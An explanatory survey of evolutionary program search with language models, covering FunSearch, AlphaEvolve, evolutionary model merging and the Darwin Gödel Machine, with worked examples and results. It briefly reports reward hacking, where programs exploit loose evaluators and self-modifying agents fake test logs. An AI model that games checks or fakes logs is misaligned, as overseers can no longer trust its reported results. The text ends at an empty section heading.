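# Archive-Based Evolutionary Search over Programs and Coding Agents

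## What archive-based evolutionary search is

Archive-based evolutionary search is a way of improving computer programs, or anything else a computer can write down and test, through repeated variation and selection. An automatic test, called the evaluator, scores each candidate. An archive stores earlier candidates, including some weak ones, and the search creates new candidates by changing ones drawn from the archive. Evolutionary search is decades old. Older systems altered code at random, but now a large language model usually reads an existing program and writes a modified one.

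Four systems show the range of the field. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves a single short function. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, extended the approach to whole files of code. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024), from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, used evolution to combine existing language models into new ones. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system of the same name, whose archive holds agents that rewrite their own code.

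### The loop

Suppose a courier firm wants a function that packs parcels into boxes that hold 10 kg each. The test shipment has eight parcels, which arrive in the order 4, 4, 6, 6, 4, 4, 6 and 6 kg. The evaluator runs the function and rejects it if any box is overweight. Otherwise, the function's score is the total weight of the parcels as a percentage of the combined capacity of the boxes it used. The parcels weigh 40 kg in total, so the best possible score is 100, which requires packing them into four full boxes.

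The archive starts with one simple candidate, A, which takes the parcels as they come and puts each in the first box with room. It needs five boxes and scores 80. One turn of the loop then goes like this:

1. Parent selection, the rule that decides which archived candidates get offspring, draws A.
2. The variation operator, here a language model, receives A's code and score and returns a changed version, B. B sorts the parcels first, lightest to heaviest, and then packs them as A did.
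3. The evaluator runs B. The light parcels pair up and waste 2 kg in each of two boxes, and every 6 kg parcel then needs a box to itself. B uses six boxes and scores 67.
4. An admission rule decides whether B goes into the archive. B runs and packs legally, so under a permissive rule it goes in, although it did worse than its parent.

On the next turn, parent selection draws B. The model reverses the sorting order to put the heaviest parcels first, producing C. Each 6 kg parcel now starts a new box, and each 4 kg parcel fills the space left in one. C uses four boxes and scores 100. The chain A, B, C is C's lineage. A real search would run for thousands of turns, because nobody would know the best possible score in advance.

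Real systems keep these steps and add other components around them. Novikov and colleagues present AlphaEvolve's central loop as six lines of code: draw a parent program and other programs as inspiration, build a prompt from them, get a proposed edit from the model, apply the edit, run the evaluator, and add the result to the database.

The method needs problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, which is how Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe FunSearch's targets. It also needs an evaluator that checks whether a program did the whole task. If the parcel evaluator did not confirm that every parcel ended up in a box, a function could pack one 6 kg parcel with one 4 kg parcel, ignore the other six, and score 100. Getting a high score without doing the work it is meant to measure is called reward hacking. The loop itself would not catch this, and selection would favour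 the function as a parent.

### Why the archive keeps weaker candidates

A search that kept only its best candidate would have discarded B and gone back to A. This method is usually called hill-climbing. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains it with the task of building a network with as many links as possible and no short loops. The search starts from a random network, adds or removes a link whenever that raises the score, and stops when no such change helps. The result is a local optimum, which is better than all its neighbours but may be much worse than the best solution elsewhere.

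In the parcel example, B scores lower than both A and C. Sorting first is a useful idea, but B sorts in the wrong order, and its score reflects only the bad result. Zhang and colleagues use the term "stepping stones" for interesting but suboptimal solutions, or features of solutions, that may make a later breakthrough possible. Nobody can tell a stepping stone from a plain failure when it first appears, so an archive lets the search postpone that decision.

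(The example is rigged, admittedly. A capable language model could jump from A to C in one edit, since packing the heaviest items first is a textbook rule. Stepping stones matter where no single edit is likely to cover the distance.)

Mouret and Clune (2015) argue in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that most search methods assume that changes to good solutions lead to better ones. This assumption fails on problems they call deceptive, where reaching the best solution requires passing through poor ones.

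Weak candidates take up almost no storage, but each offspring they produce requires a model call and an evaluator run, and most of those offspring will also be poor. Parent selection therefore has to divide limited compute between improving the best current candidates and exploring alternatives. FunSearch favours short, high-scoring programs. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents that have few offspring so far, but gives every archived agent some chance of selection.

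### Islands and MAP-Elites

If selection favours high scores, the descendants of one early success can soon fill even a large archive with near-copies. Two older techniques guard against this loss of variety, and both also appear in systems built on language models.

Islands are sub-populations that evolve independently. A mediocre but unusual line of programs has time to develop because it does not compete with the leaders on other islands. Some exchange is still necessary so that good discoveries can spread. At intervals, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best program, deletes the programs on the worse half, and restarts each emptied island from a copy of a leading program on a surviving one.

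MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites) keeps the best candidate of each kind. The user supplies two functions: *f*(*x*) measures how well a candidate *x* performs, and *b*(*x*) returns a short list of numbers that describe what kind of candidate it is. The algorithm divides the range of those numbers into cells, each of which holds at most one candidate, its elite. It fills the first cells with random candidates, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, varies its elite to get a new candidate *x′*, and computes *f*(*x′*) and *b*(*x′*). If the cell given by *b*(*x′*) is empty or its elite performs worse than *x′*, then *x′* becomes the cell's elite. Otherwise the algorithm discards *x′*. In Mouret and Clune's example, *f* measures a robot's speed and *b* returns its height and weight, so the search yields the fastest tall, heavy robot, the fastest tall, light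 robot, and so on.

In the parcel example, suppose the only feature is whether a function sorts before packing, which gives two cells. A occupies the "does not sort" cell with a score of 80. B scores 67 and enters the "sorts" cell because it is empty. B then becomes a parent and is replaced by its offspring C, which scores 100. A keeps its cell as the best function that does not sort. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume* compares this to ecology, where individuals compete within a niche but species in different niches do not compete directly. Researchers call such methods quality-diversity algorithms.

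The choice of features affects which programs MAP-Elites keeps. If the feature were program length, A and B might fall in the same cell, and MAP-Elites would then reject B, just as hill-climbing does. AlphaEvolve's database draws on both islands and MAP-Elites. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of the properties along which the database maintains diversity.

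Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites produces more varied results than standard search algorithms and often finds a better overall winner. They suggest that "goal switching" is one reason, since the easiest path to a good candidate for one cell may go through a candidate from a distant cell. But they released the paper as a preliminary draft and warned that they would redo all its experiments, so it is more reliable as a description of the algorithm than as evidence of its performance.

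### From random edits to language models

The idea of evolving programs goes back to genetic programming, which took shape in the 1980s. Its variation operators were mutation, which randomly changes one parent's code, and crossover, which combines pieces of two parents' code. In 1987, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that evolution could improve the learning procedure that generates candidate solutions, as well as the solutions themselves, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026).

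Random edits take little compute, but most are useless because a random change to working code usually breaks it. For a long time, the main progress was in selection. Novelty search, developed by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, ignored performance and selected only for behaviour unlike anything seen before. On deceptive problems, it could beat searches that selected for progress towards the goal. MAP-Elites made performance a criterion again, but compared candidates only with others in the same cell of the archive.

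Language models changed how evolutionary search varies programs. A model trained on large amounts of code can edit a parent program while respecting its syntax, following its logic and taking account of the user's written advice. Georgiev and colleagues contrast such edits with "random character flips". Other systems used language models this way before FunSearch, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues credit earlier work on synthetic problems, puzzles and neural network design. The novelty they claimed was the discovery of results unknown to mathematicians. FunSearch's prompts also contain two earlier programs at a time, which lets the model combine features of both, roughly as crossover used to do.

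Calling a language model is far slower than making a random edit. Georgiev and colleagues estimate that a search using one often examines thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than a conventional search, so each edit has to be correspondingly better.

### Models, scaffolds, artifacts and agents

A foundation model is a large pretrained model, such as a language model, that a system calls on. By itself it turns an input into an output and retains nothing between calls. So that it can work through a programming task, engineers surround it with a scaffold, sometimes called a harness, which consists of prompts, tools, memory, and the control logic that determines what happens when. Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, and Σ is the scaffold. A coding agent is an agent that can read, write and run code.

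The pair makes it easy to see what a search changes. A model is frozen if θ stays the same throughout the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses frozen models and changes only Σ. Its first agent has just two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views and edits files, and later agents differ from it in their scaffold code. Any gain in such a search therefore comes from a better scaffold around the same model.

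Artifacts and agents differ in the part they play in producing their successors. The parcel functions are artifacts. When the search draws B as a parent, B's text goes into a prompt and influences what the model writes, but B does none of the writing. C packs parcels perfectly but is no better than A at improving packing functions, because neither function writes code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the selected parent is an agent that examines logs of its own performance, proposes a new feature, and edits a copy of its own code to produce the offspring. Because of this self-modification, a change to the parent can affect both its score and the quality of the next change.

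Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*. They say that repairing a program or making it faster changes the result of a task, while self-evolution requires a lasting change to the agent that performs the task. They put AlphaEvolve's search over algorithms in the first category.

Whether something counts as an artifact depends on its role in the search, whatever it is called. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method, Automated Design of Agentic Systems, in which a fixed agent designs other agents, which are then tested on a benchmark. These designs are agents in the everyday sense, but they are artifacts within that search because none of them designs its successors. The distinction is less clear in AlphaEvolve, which can evolve the instructions in its prompts alongside the programs, so part of what it evolves affects how it makes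 variations.

### The four systems compared

| System | Date | What the search stores | What makes the variations | What gives the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | December 2023 | Short Python functions, on islands | A frozen language model | A function, written by the user, that runs each program and measures its output |
| Evolutionary model merging | March 2024 | Recipes for combining models: mixing proportions, or a path through their layers | CMA-ES, a numerical evolutionary algorithm | Performance of the merged model on a chosen task, such as maths problems in Japanese |
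| AlphaEvolve | May 2025 | Programs, up to whole files | Two language models, one fast and one more capable | A function written by the user, which can return several scores |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | May 2025 | Coding agents | The selected parent agent, which edits its own scaffold | Success on SWE-bench or Polyglot, two sets of programming tasks |

Model merging fits the pattern least well. No language model writes the variations, and the method works with a current population and a best result so far, whereas the others keep a lasting archive of parents. It belongs in the comparison because it selects foundation models, which shows that a search can produce a very capable object that does not itself generate the next one.

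The Darwin Gödel Machine stands apart for the opposite reason, and it raises the two most important questions here. The first is whether selecting agents differs importantly from selecting the programs or models that a search produces, or is the same loop with a more complicated candidate. The second is what reward hacking by self-modifying agents, including faking test logs, shows about such systems and what it leaves open.

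## FunSearch and the evolution of a single function

FunSearch is the simplest of the four systems because it evolves only one short function, and the user writes the rest of the program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the method mainly on the cap set problem from pure mathematics and a stricter version of the parcel-packing task.

### The cap set problem

A cap set is a set of points with no three in a line, in a space where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Arithmetic wraps around after 2, so 1 + 2 = 0, and three different points lie on a line exactly when they add up to zero in every coordinate. In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap sets have four, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The cards in the game Set correspond to points in four dimensions, because each card has four features with three possible values each. A winning triple is three points in a line,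 and the largest collection of cards without one has 20.

Mathematicians don't know how large a cap set can get as the number of dimensions, *n*, grows. They have found the exact maximum only up to *n* = 6, where it is 112 points. The eight-dimensional space has 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate the search space at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰, so nobody can try every set. But a computer can check a single set almost instantly. Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points.

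### One function inside a fixed skeleton

FunSearch does not ask the model for a list of points. It asks for a rule that ranks them. The rest of the program, which the user writes and the search never touches, is the skeleton. For cap sets, the skeleton does three things:

1. It lists every point and calls the evolving function, `priority`, to get a number for each.
2. It goes through the points from the highest number to the lowest, adding each one unless it would complete a line with two points already chosen.
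3. It passes the finished set to the evaluator, which returns its size.

The first version of `priority` returns 0 for every point, so all points tie and the skeleton takes them in numerical order. In two dimensions it accepts (0,0) and (0,1), skips (0,2) because that would complete a line, accepts (1,0) and (1,1), and rejects the rest for the same reason. Four points is the maximum in two dimensions. In n dimensions, the same function yields the 2ⁿ points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. In eight dimensions that is 256 points, about half the old record, and only a better ranking can improve on it.

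The skeleton never adds a point that would complete a line, so a bad `priority` function can produce a small cap set but not an invalid one. FunSearch also runs each program in a sandbox without internet access and discards programs that crash or exceed their limits (30 seconds and 2 GB of memory for cap sets).

### What the model receives

To build a prompt, FunSearch picks one of ten islands at random and draws two programs from it. It names the worse one `priority_v0` and the better one `priority_v1`, then adds the first line of a function called `priority_v2` and leaves the body for the model to write. The prompt omits the scores, so only the numbering shows which program did better. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two examples worked better than one and that further examples added little.

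FunSearch used Codey, a Google model tuned on code. The researchers chose a fast model over a more capable one because the search took roughly a million attempts for the reported results. Each prompt yields four new functions, and those that run correctly go back to the island their parents came from. The pseudocode in the supplement also rejects any function that calls one of its ancestors, so `priority_v2` may copy lines from `priority_v1` but cannot call it.

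### How the archive chooses parents

Besides using islands, FunSearch guards against near-copies by grouping the programs on each island by signature, the list of a program's scores on the test inputs. Suppose the parcel evaluator used three shipments. Functions scoring (80, 90, 100) and (90, 90, 90) would have the same average but belong to different groups, while a hundred functions that all score (80, 90, 100) would share one group.

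FunSearch first chooses a group. If group *i* has score *sᵢ*, usually the average of its signature, the probability of choosing it is

*Pᵢ* = exp(*sᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ* / *T*), where *T* = *T*₀ × (1 − (*n* mod *N*) / *N*).

Here *n* is the number of programs on the island, no longer the number of dimensions. *T* is a temperature. A high value spreads the choice across groups, and a low one concentrates it on the best ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues set *T*₀ to 0.1 and *N* to 30,000.

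If the parcel functions A, B and C are treated as three groups and their scores are written as fractions, dividing each score by a temperature of *T* = 0.1 gives 8 for A, 6.7 for B and 10 for C. The exponentials of these values are about 2,981, 812 and 22,026, which add up to 25,819. Each group's probability is its share of that total. By the time the island holds 15,000 programs, *T* has fallen to 0.05.

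| Group | Score | Probability at *T* = 0.1 | Probability at *T* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.00 | 85% | 98.1% |
| A | 0.80 | 12% | 1.8% |
| B | 0.67 | 3% | 0.1% |

The temperature falls until the island reaches 30,000 programs, then resets to 0.1. In each cycle, selection therefore shifts gradually from fairly open to almost entirely greedy.

The choice depends heavily on the units of the score. If the same three scores were entered as 100, 80 and 67, C would be chosen almost every time. The published cap set evaluator returns the raw size of the set. If those sizes enter the formula unscaled, a group scoring 512 is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 511, and nearly all the variety has to come from the islands.

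Within the chosen group, FunSearch favours shorter programs. (The printed formula has a sign slip and, read literally, favours longer ones. The text and the pseudocode's title both make the intention clear.)

Every four hours, FunSearch resets the weaker of its ten islands and restarts each one with a program from a randomly chosen surviving island. In effect, the islands are small experiments, and the promising ones run longer.

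### Cap set results

FunSearch found a 512-point cap set in eight dimensions, 16 points larger than the previous record. It matched the known records in dimensions three to seven. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the eight-dimensional experiment 140 times, and only four runs reached 512 points.

The winning function was short enough to study. It gave special weight to points whose entries matched at mirrored positions, and from that clue the researchers worked out an explicit description of the 512-point set as four blocks of 128 points. *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹* (2026) raises the nine-dimensional record from 1,082 to 1,104 with a cap set in three layers, and the two outer layers are each equivalent to FunSearch's set. The construction starts from a classical cap set of 236 points, so older mathematics could have led to 512 points, although nobody had reported this. The paper still lists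 512 as the best known size in eight dimensions.

FunSearch also improved the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension. The size of the largest cap set in *n* dimensions grows roughly like *C*ⁿ, and mathematicians had already shown that *C* lies between 2.2180 and 2.756. The 512-point set does not raise the lower bound, since the eighth root of 512 is only about 2.18. Better lower bounds come from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones. FunSearch evolved a priority function for these too, and its first success raised the lower bound to 2.2184.

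When the researchers read the code, they noticed that it treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three. They checked that rotating the coordinates within any group left the admissible set unchanged. To see the pattern more clearly, they had rerun FunSearch with a small penalty for every high-ranked vector that the skeleton had to skip. They then restricted the search to sets with this symmetry. According to a first-person account in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), "we quickly discovered much larger admissible sets than before". The largest had 237,984 vectors and gave a bound of 2.2202.

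All 15 of the admissible-set runs beat the old bound, so this result is much more dependable than the 512-point set. *X-evolve* (2025), a later method that also uses language models, raised the bound to 2.2203. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (2026) cites a further bound announced in September 2026, so 2.2203 may no longer be the record.

Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, called the excitement about FunSearch unwarranted. He judged that the technique was not especially promising and that its contribution to mathematics was not unusually great. His view has some support, since the lower bound rose by 0.0022 and remains more than half a unit below the upper bound. But a new record does establish that the model was not reciting a known answer, which was the main reason for choosing open problems. *Generative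 Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) warns that any model trained since may have had the winning program in its training data, so repeating the result with a newer model would not rule out recitation.

### Packing boxes as the items arrive

The second problem is online bin packing, in which each item must go into a box as soon as it arrives. The parcel function C wouldn't be allowed here, because sorting requires seeing the whole shipment first. Two standard rules are first fit, which uses the first box with room for the item, and best fit, which uses the fullest box that still has room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores every available box.

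Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how far the number of boxes used exceeded a theoretical minimum. The OR sets are a standard benchmark, and the Weibull sets draw item sizes from a distribution common in scheduling problems.

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (120 items) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4 (1,000 items) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull (5,000 items) | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
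| Weibull (100,000 items) | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

All ten runs on the Weibull data beat both standard rules. Most of the evolved functions use the fullest box only if the item fits tightly, and otherwise leave a larger gap. In the OR sets no item is smaller than 20, so best fit sometimes leaves gaps of 18 or 19 that no item can fill.

These functions handled far more items than they were trained on, but the item sizes came from the same distributions. The best OR function is a series of fixed thresholds suited to boxes of capacity 150 and items of size 20 to 100, and there is no reason to expect it to suit other shipments. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested five language-model-generated heuristics on larger and more varied collections. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) summarises benchmarking of this kind as showing that many such heuristics overfit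 and do poorly outside narrow clusters of cases. Selection uses only scores on the training shipments, which don't measure performance on other shipments.

### Which components matter

Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed one component at a time to find out what drives the results. They ran each version of the system five times, aiming to find a symmetric admissible set of 3,003 vectors. The full system found the complete set twice. With one example per prompt instead of two, it succeeded once. It never succeeded with a single island, without the skeleton, or without evolution, in which case the model wrote every program from the starting prompt.

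Two successes out of five versus one is no evidence of a difference. The average sizes are more informative, and removing either the skeleton or evolution reduced them most. But the version without evolution is a weak baseline because it never showed the model a good program. A simpler way of reusing good programs might have done as well as evolution.

The choice of model also mattered. With StarCoder, a smaller open model, FunSearch never completed the set but still beat the earlier bound on *C*. When random edits to the code replaced the model, the search stalled at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs, and the researchers had to keep adding operations by hand to make the edits workable. Random edits still did better than the researchers expected, which they credited to the skeleton and the evolutionary loop. A more powerful model may add little. *Bruhat intervals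 that are large hypercubes* (2026), which used FunSearch on a problem about permutations, reports anecdotally that larger models brought no visible benefit.

Reproducing one of these experiments with StarCoder would take about two days and, by the researchers' estimate, $800 to $1,400 of cloud computing.

### What the search can reach

Romera-Paredes and colleagues name three conditions for a problem to suit FunSearch. The evaluator must be efficient, its score must show degrees of improvement, and the user must be able to isolate the part worth evolving. Theorem proving fails the second condition, because a proof that almost works gives no obvious partial score. AlphaEvolve later relaxed the third by evolving whole files. *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve, unlike FunSearch, is not tied to Python.

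Program length also limits what FunSearch can find. In principle, the cap set skeleton can produce any cap set, because a priority function could list the set's points and rank them above the rest. But for a set with no pattern, that function would be as long as the list, and a language model has almost no chance of writing it. FunSearch finds objects that a few lines of code can describe, such as the set of 237,984 vectors and the symmetric admissible sets it kept finding in twelve dimensions. Fewer than 1% of the full-size admissible sets in twelve dimensions have this symmetry, yet all three runs that found a full-size set found a symmetric one. This bias toward regular objects would hinder the search on a problem whose best solutions are irregular. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that the original paper does not address whether FunSearch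 can survey the entire space of priority programs.

FunSearch's functions, like the parcel functions, are artifacts, so a stored function affects its successors in only two ways. Its text can appear in a prompt, and its score influences how often it appears, whether it is the better or the worse example, and whether its island survives the next reset. Length also has a small effect on how often a function appears. The examples can still have a large influence. The run without evolution used the same model and evaluator as the full system, but its prompt never improved.

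## AlphaEvolve and the evolution of whole programs

With FunSearch, the user had to decide in advance which short function was worth evolving. AlphaEvolve lets the user mark blocks of code anywhere in a codebase, and the search may rewrite whatever lies inside them. Novikov and colleagues list these differences between the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
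| Time to test one candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerator chips at once |
| Model calls per search | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from better models | None | Yes |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs with their scores, instructions, background material |
| Scores | One | One or several |

The rows depend on each other because a search that needs only thousands of candidates can use a better model for each edit and test each result for far longer, with up to around 100 hours of computing per candidate.

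### One candidate's route through the loop

The user supplies a complete, working program and a function called `evaluate` that returns one or more scores. Comments in the program mark the start and end of each block that the search may change, and the code outside these blocks is the skeleton. The starting program can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains a neural network to classify images:

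1. The database supplies a parent program, whose network classifies 86.2% of the test images correctly, and an earlier program that manages 79.6%.
2. The prompt sampler puts both programs into a prompt along with their scores, some general instructions and the rules for writing edits. Users can add equations, code or whole research papers.
3. A Gemini model replies that the parent's network is too small. It proposes six processing blocks instead of three, and a training method that discourages overfitting.
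4. The model writes this proposal as two search-and-replace edits. Each one quotes the exact lines to remove and gives the new lines. AlphaEvolve applies them to the parent's code to make the offspring.
5. The evaluators run the offspring on a small scale, which catches programs that crash. If the user has set up a cascade of tests, the offspring moves on to a harder test only if it did well enough on the easier ones.
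6. The database receives the offspring along with its scores and output.

The model writes its edits as diffs, so it can change a few lines of a long file without rewriting the rest. For very short programs, AlphaEvolve can have the model rewrite the whole program instead. AlphaEvolve works on many candidates at once, so a slow test of one does not delay the others.

The white paper's section on the database has only one sentence about how the database combines MAP-Elites and islands. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* adds that only correct, top-ranked programs return to the database, whereas the published loop adds every result. The two descriptions would be compatible if the database receives every candidate but keeps only the best in each cell.

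Novikov and colleagues found that returning several scores often improves results even when the user cares about only one of them. They tentatively suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, so prompts that mix them lead the model to more varied ideas. In the parcel example, a second score for speed might keep a fast but wasteful packing function in the archive, and a later edit could borrow from it.

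### Evolving a search instead of an answer

For most of its mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the desired object, whereas FunSearch's priority function builds a cap set directly. Georgiev, Tao and colleagues call this search mode. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and is scored on the quality of the best object it finds. This compensates for the slowness of language models, because one model call produces a program that can examine millions of objects without further calls.

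Each new program starts from the best object found so far, so its score partly reflects the quality of that object. Early in a run, selection favours programs that make large improvements to a poor starting point, and later it favours programs that make fine adjustments to a good one. The final record may therefore come from a chain of programs, none of which could have reached it alone. These programs do not edit code, so they are still artifacts.

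The drawback of search mode is that the winning programs are hard to interpret. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a general rule, they used a generalizer mode, which scores one program on many sizes of the same problem. For one problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, this mode produced a construction that worked for infinitely many sizes. Another Google system, Deep Think, then proved a formula for the construction's size, and a third, AlphaProof, rewrote the proof so that a computer could check it.

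### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

The best-known AlphaEvolve result concerns matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method for two 4×4 matrices multiplies individual numbers 64 times. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. Saving one more is worthwhile because a large matrix can be treated as a 4×4 grid of blocks, each of which is another 4×4 grid, and the saving applies at every level. After ten levels, enough for a matrix with about a million rows, a 48-multiplication method needs 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

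AlphaEvolve evolved the code of a standard numerical optimiser, which adjusts a table of numbers until they describe a valid multiplication method. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the numbers to the nearest half before checking them, so that an approximate method could not pass as an exact one. Georgiev and colleagues caught programs exploiting looser checks on other problems. Over 15 successive edits, the models added random noise to the optimiser, rewarded it for whole and half numbers, and changed many of its settings.

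The search found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. It also reduced the best known number of multiplications for 13 other sizes, for example from 66 to 63 for a 3×4 matrix times a 4×7 one. For 3×3 matrices, it only matched the existing record of 23.

Novikov and colleagues describe the 4×4 result as the first improvement on Strassen "in this setting" in 56 years. The qualification is needed because AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had already reached 47 multiplications, though only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Other methods also use fewer than Strassen's 49, but they do not work when the entries are themselves matrices, so they cannot be applied recursively.

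Even apart from those exceptions, AlphaEvolve may not have been first. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic note in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) that someone had already announced a similar result. In their follow-up, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), they add that the earlier method cannot be expressed without complex numbers.

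AlphaEvolve's method can be rewritten without complex numbers, although its developers did not know this when they published it. Dumas and other mathematicians later found a change of coordinates that turns it into an equivalent method using only fractions, which works in any number system that allows division by two. This matters because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications, which would wipe out the saving on matrices of ordinary numbers. The two 48-multiplication methods are therefore different, and AlphaEvolve's is the more widely usable.

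### The tally of mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. Starting each time from a simple or random construction, it matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. They point out that many of the constructions it only matched are probably already optimal.

AlphaEvolve's improvements vary in size. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. It also lowered the upper bound in a problem of Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The improvement was larger in a packing problem, where it reduced the side length of the smallest known hexagon that holds a certain number of smaller hexagons from 4.000 to 3.942.

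These percentages don't measure success in mathematics generally, because the researchers chose the problems, many at the suggestion of Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, and all of them ask for an object that a computer can score. Georgiev and colleagues later reported on 67 problems, including some they had tried only briefly and some where AlphaEvolve failed to match the literature. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They judge that it excels at finding constructions that were already within reach but that nobody had taken the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

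How much the user knows makes a large difference. One problem asks for the smallest Nikodym set, a set of points such that every point in the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a plane of *q*² points, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only about *q* log *q* points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible, without explaining how. It began finding much smaller sets immediately, and eventually reached the size they had named. (The hint may have helped the model to recall published work, though that would not explain everything, since it found several different constructions.)

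Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem usually took them no more than a few hours. By contrast, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied how subject experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting their scores before the search reliably produced valid solutions. The difference probably comes from the kinds of problems involved. A mathematician can often write down exactly what counts as a better sphere packing, whereas in other fields part of the work is finding out what the score should be.

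### Which components matter

Novikov and colleagues repeated the matrix task with one component switched off at a time. In the version without evolution, the model always received the starting program instead of earlier successes. The other four versions removed the background material from the prompt, used only a small model, evolved a single function instead of the whole file, or stopped AlphaEvolve from evolving its own prompt instructions. The full system did better than all five. On kissing numbers, they tested only the versions without evolution and without background material, and the full system again did better.

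The AlphaEvolve experiments ran each version of the system only three times, on two kinds of problem. None of the versions replaced the database with a simpler one, such as a list of the ten best programs. The experiments are therefore good evidence for building on earlier successes, but no evidence that MAP-Elites or islands are the best way to do it. FunSearch's comparison without evolution had the same weakness.

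The benefit from better models depends on the problem. On a problem about functions combined with themselves, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. But the expensive model cost roughly 15 times as much per unit of input and 30 times as much per unit of output, so the cheap one cost far less overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On the Nikodym problem, however, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that mixed the two sometimes beat runs with only the best models, possibly because the weaker model's suggestions added variety.

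### Data centres and kernels

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. One task was a version of the parcel problem. Jobs arrive at a data centre, each needing some processor capacity and some memory, and a scheduler called Borg places each one on a machine. A machine that runs out of memory cannot take more jobs, so its idle processors go to waste.

AlphaEvolve evolved the function that ranks the available machines. If *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory, the function is

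score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free before | *c* | *m* | Score | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 cores, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 2 cores, 8 GB |
| Y | 16 cores, 10 GB | 0.125 | 0.8 | −7.5 | 14 cores, 2 GB |
| Z | 20 cores, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 18 cores, 72 GB |

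Y does worst because the job would leave 14 cores with almost no memory. The last two terms of the formula penalise this imbalance and are smallest when *c* and *m* are equal. The first two terms favour emptier machines, which is the opposite of best fit.

The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the function on recent workloads that the search had not used. After Google deployed the function, measurements confirmed the simulated gain. It recovers on average 0.7% of Google's total computing resources compared with the scheduling rule it replaced. These results are stronger evidence than most of FunSearch's packing results, because they come from the conditions in which the function had to work.

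AlphaEvolve also optimised kernels, the small and heavily used routines that run on accelerator chips. It evolved a rule for cutting large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit the chip, using half of the matrix shapes for the search and the other half to test the result. The evolved rule made the kernels 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which suggests that these kernels took up only about a twentieth of that time. A different kernel computes attention when a trained model is in use. A compiler had already optimised its code, and AlphaEvolve made it 32% faster.

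In the fourth task, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming Google chip, and the designers confirmed that the change was correct. But the software that processes such designs at a later stage had independently found the same saving.

### The loop through Gemini

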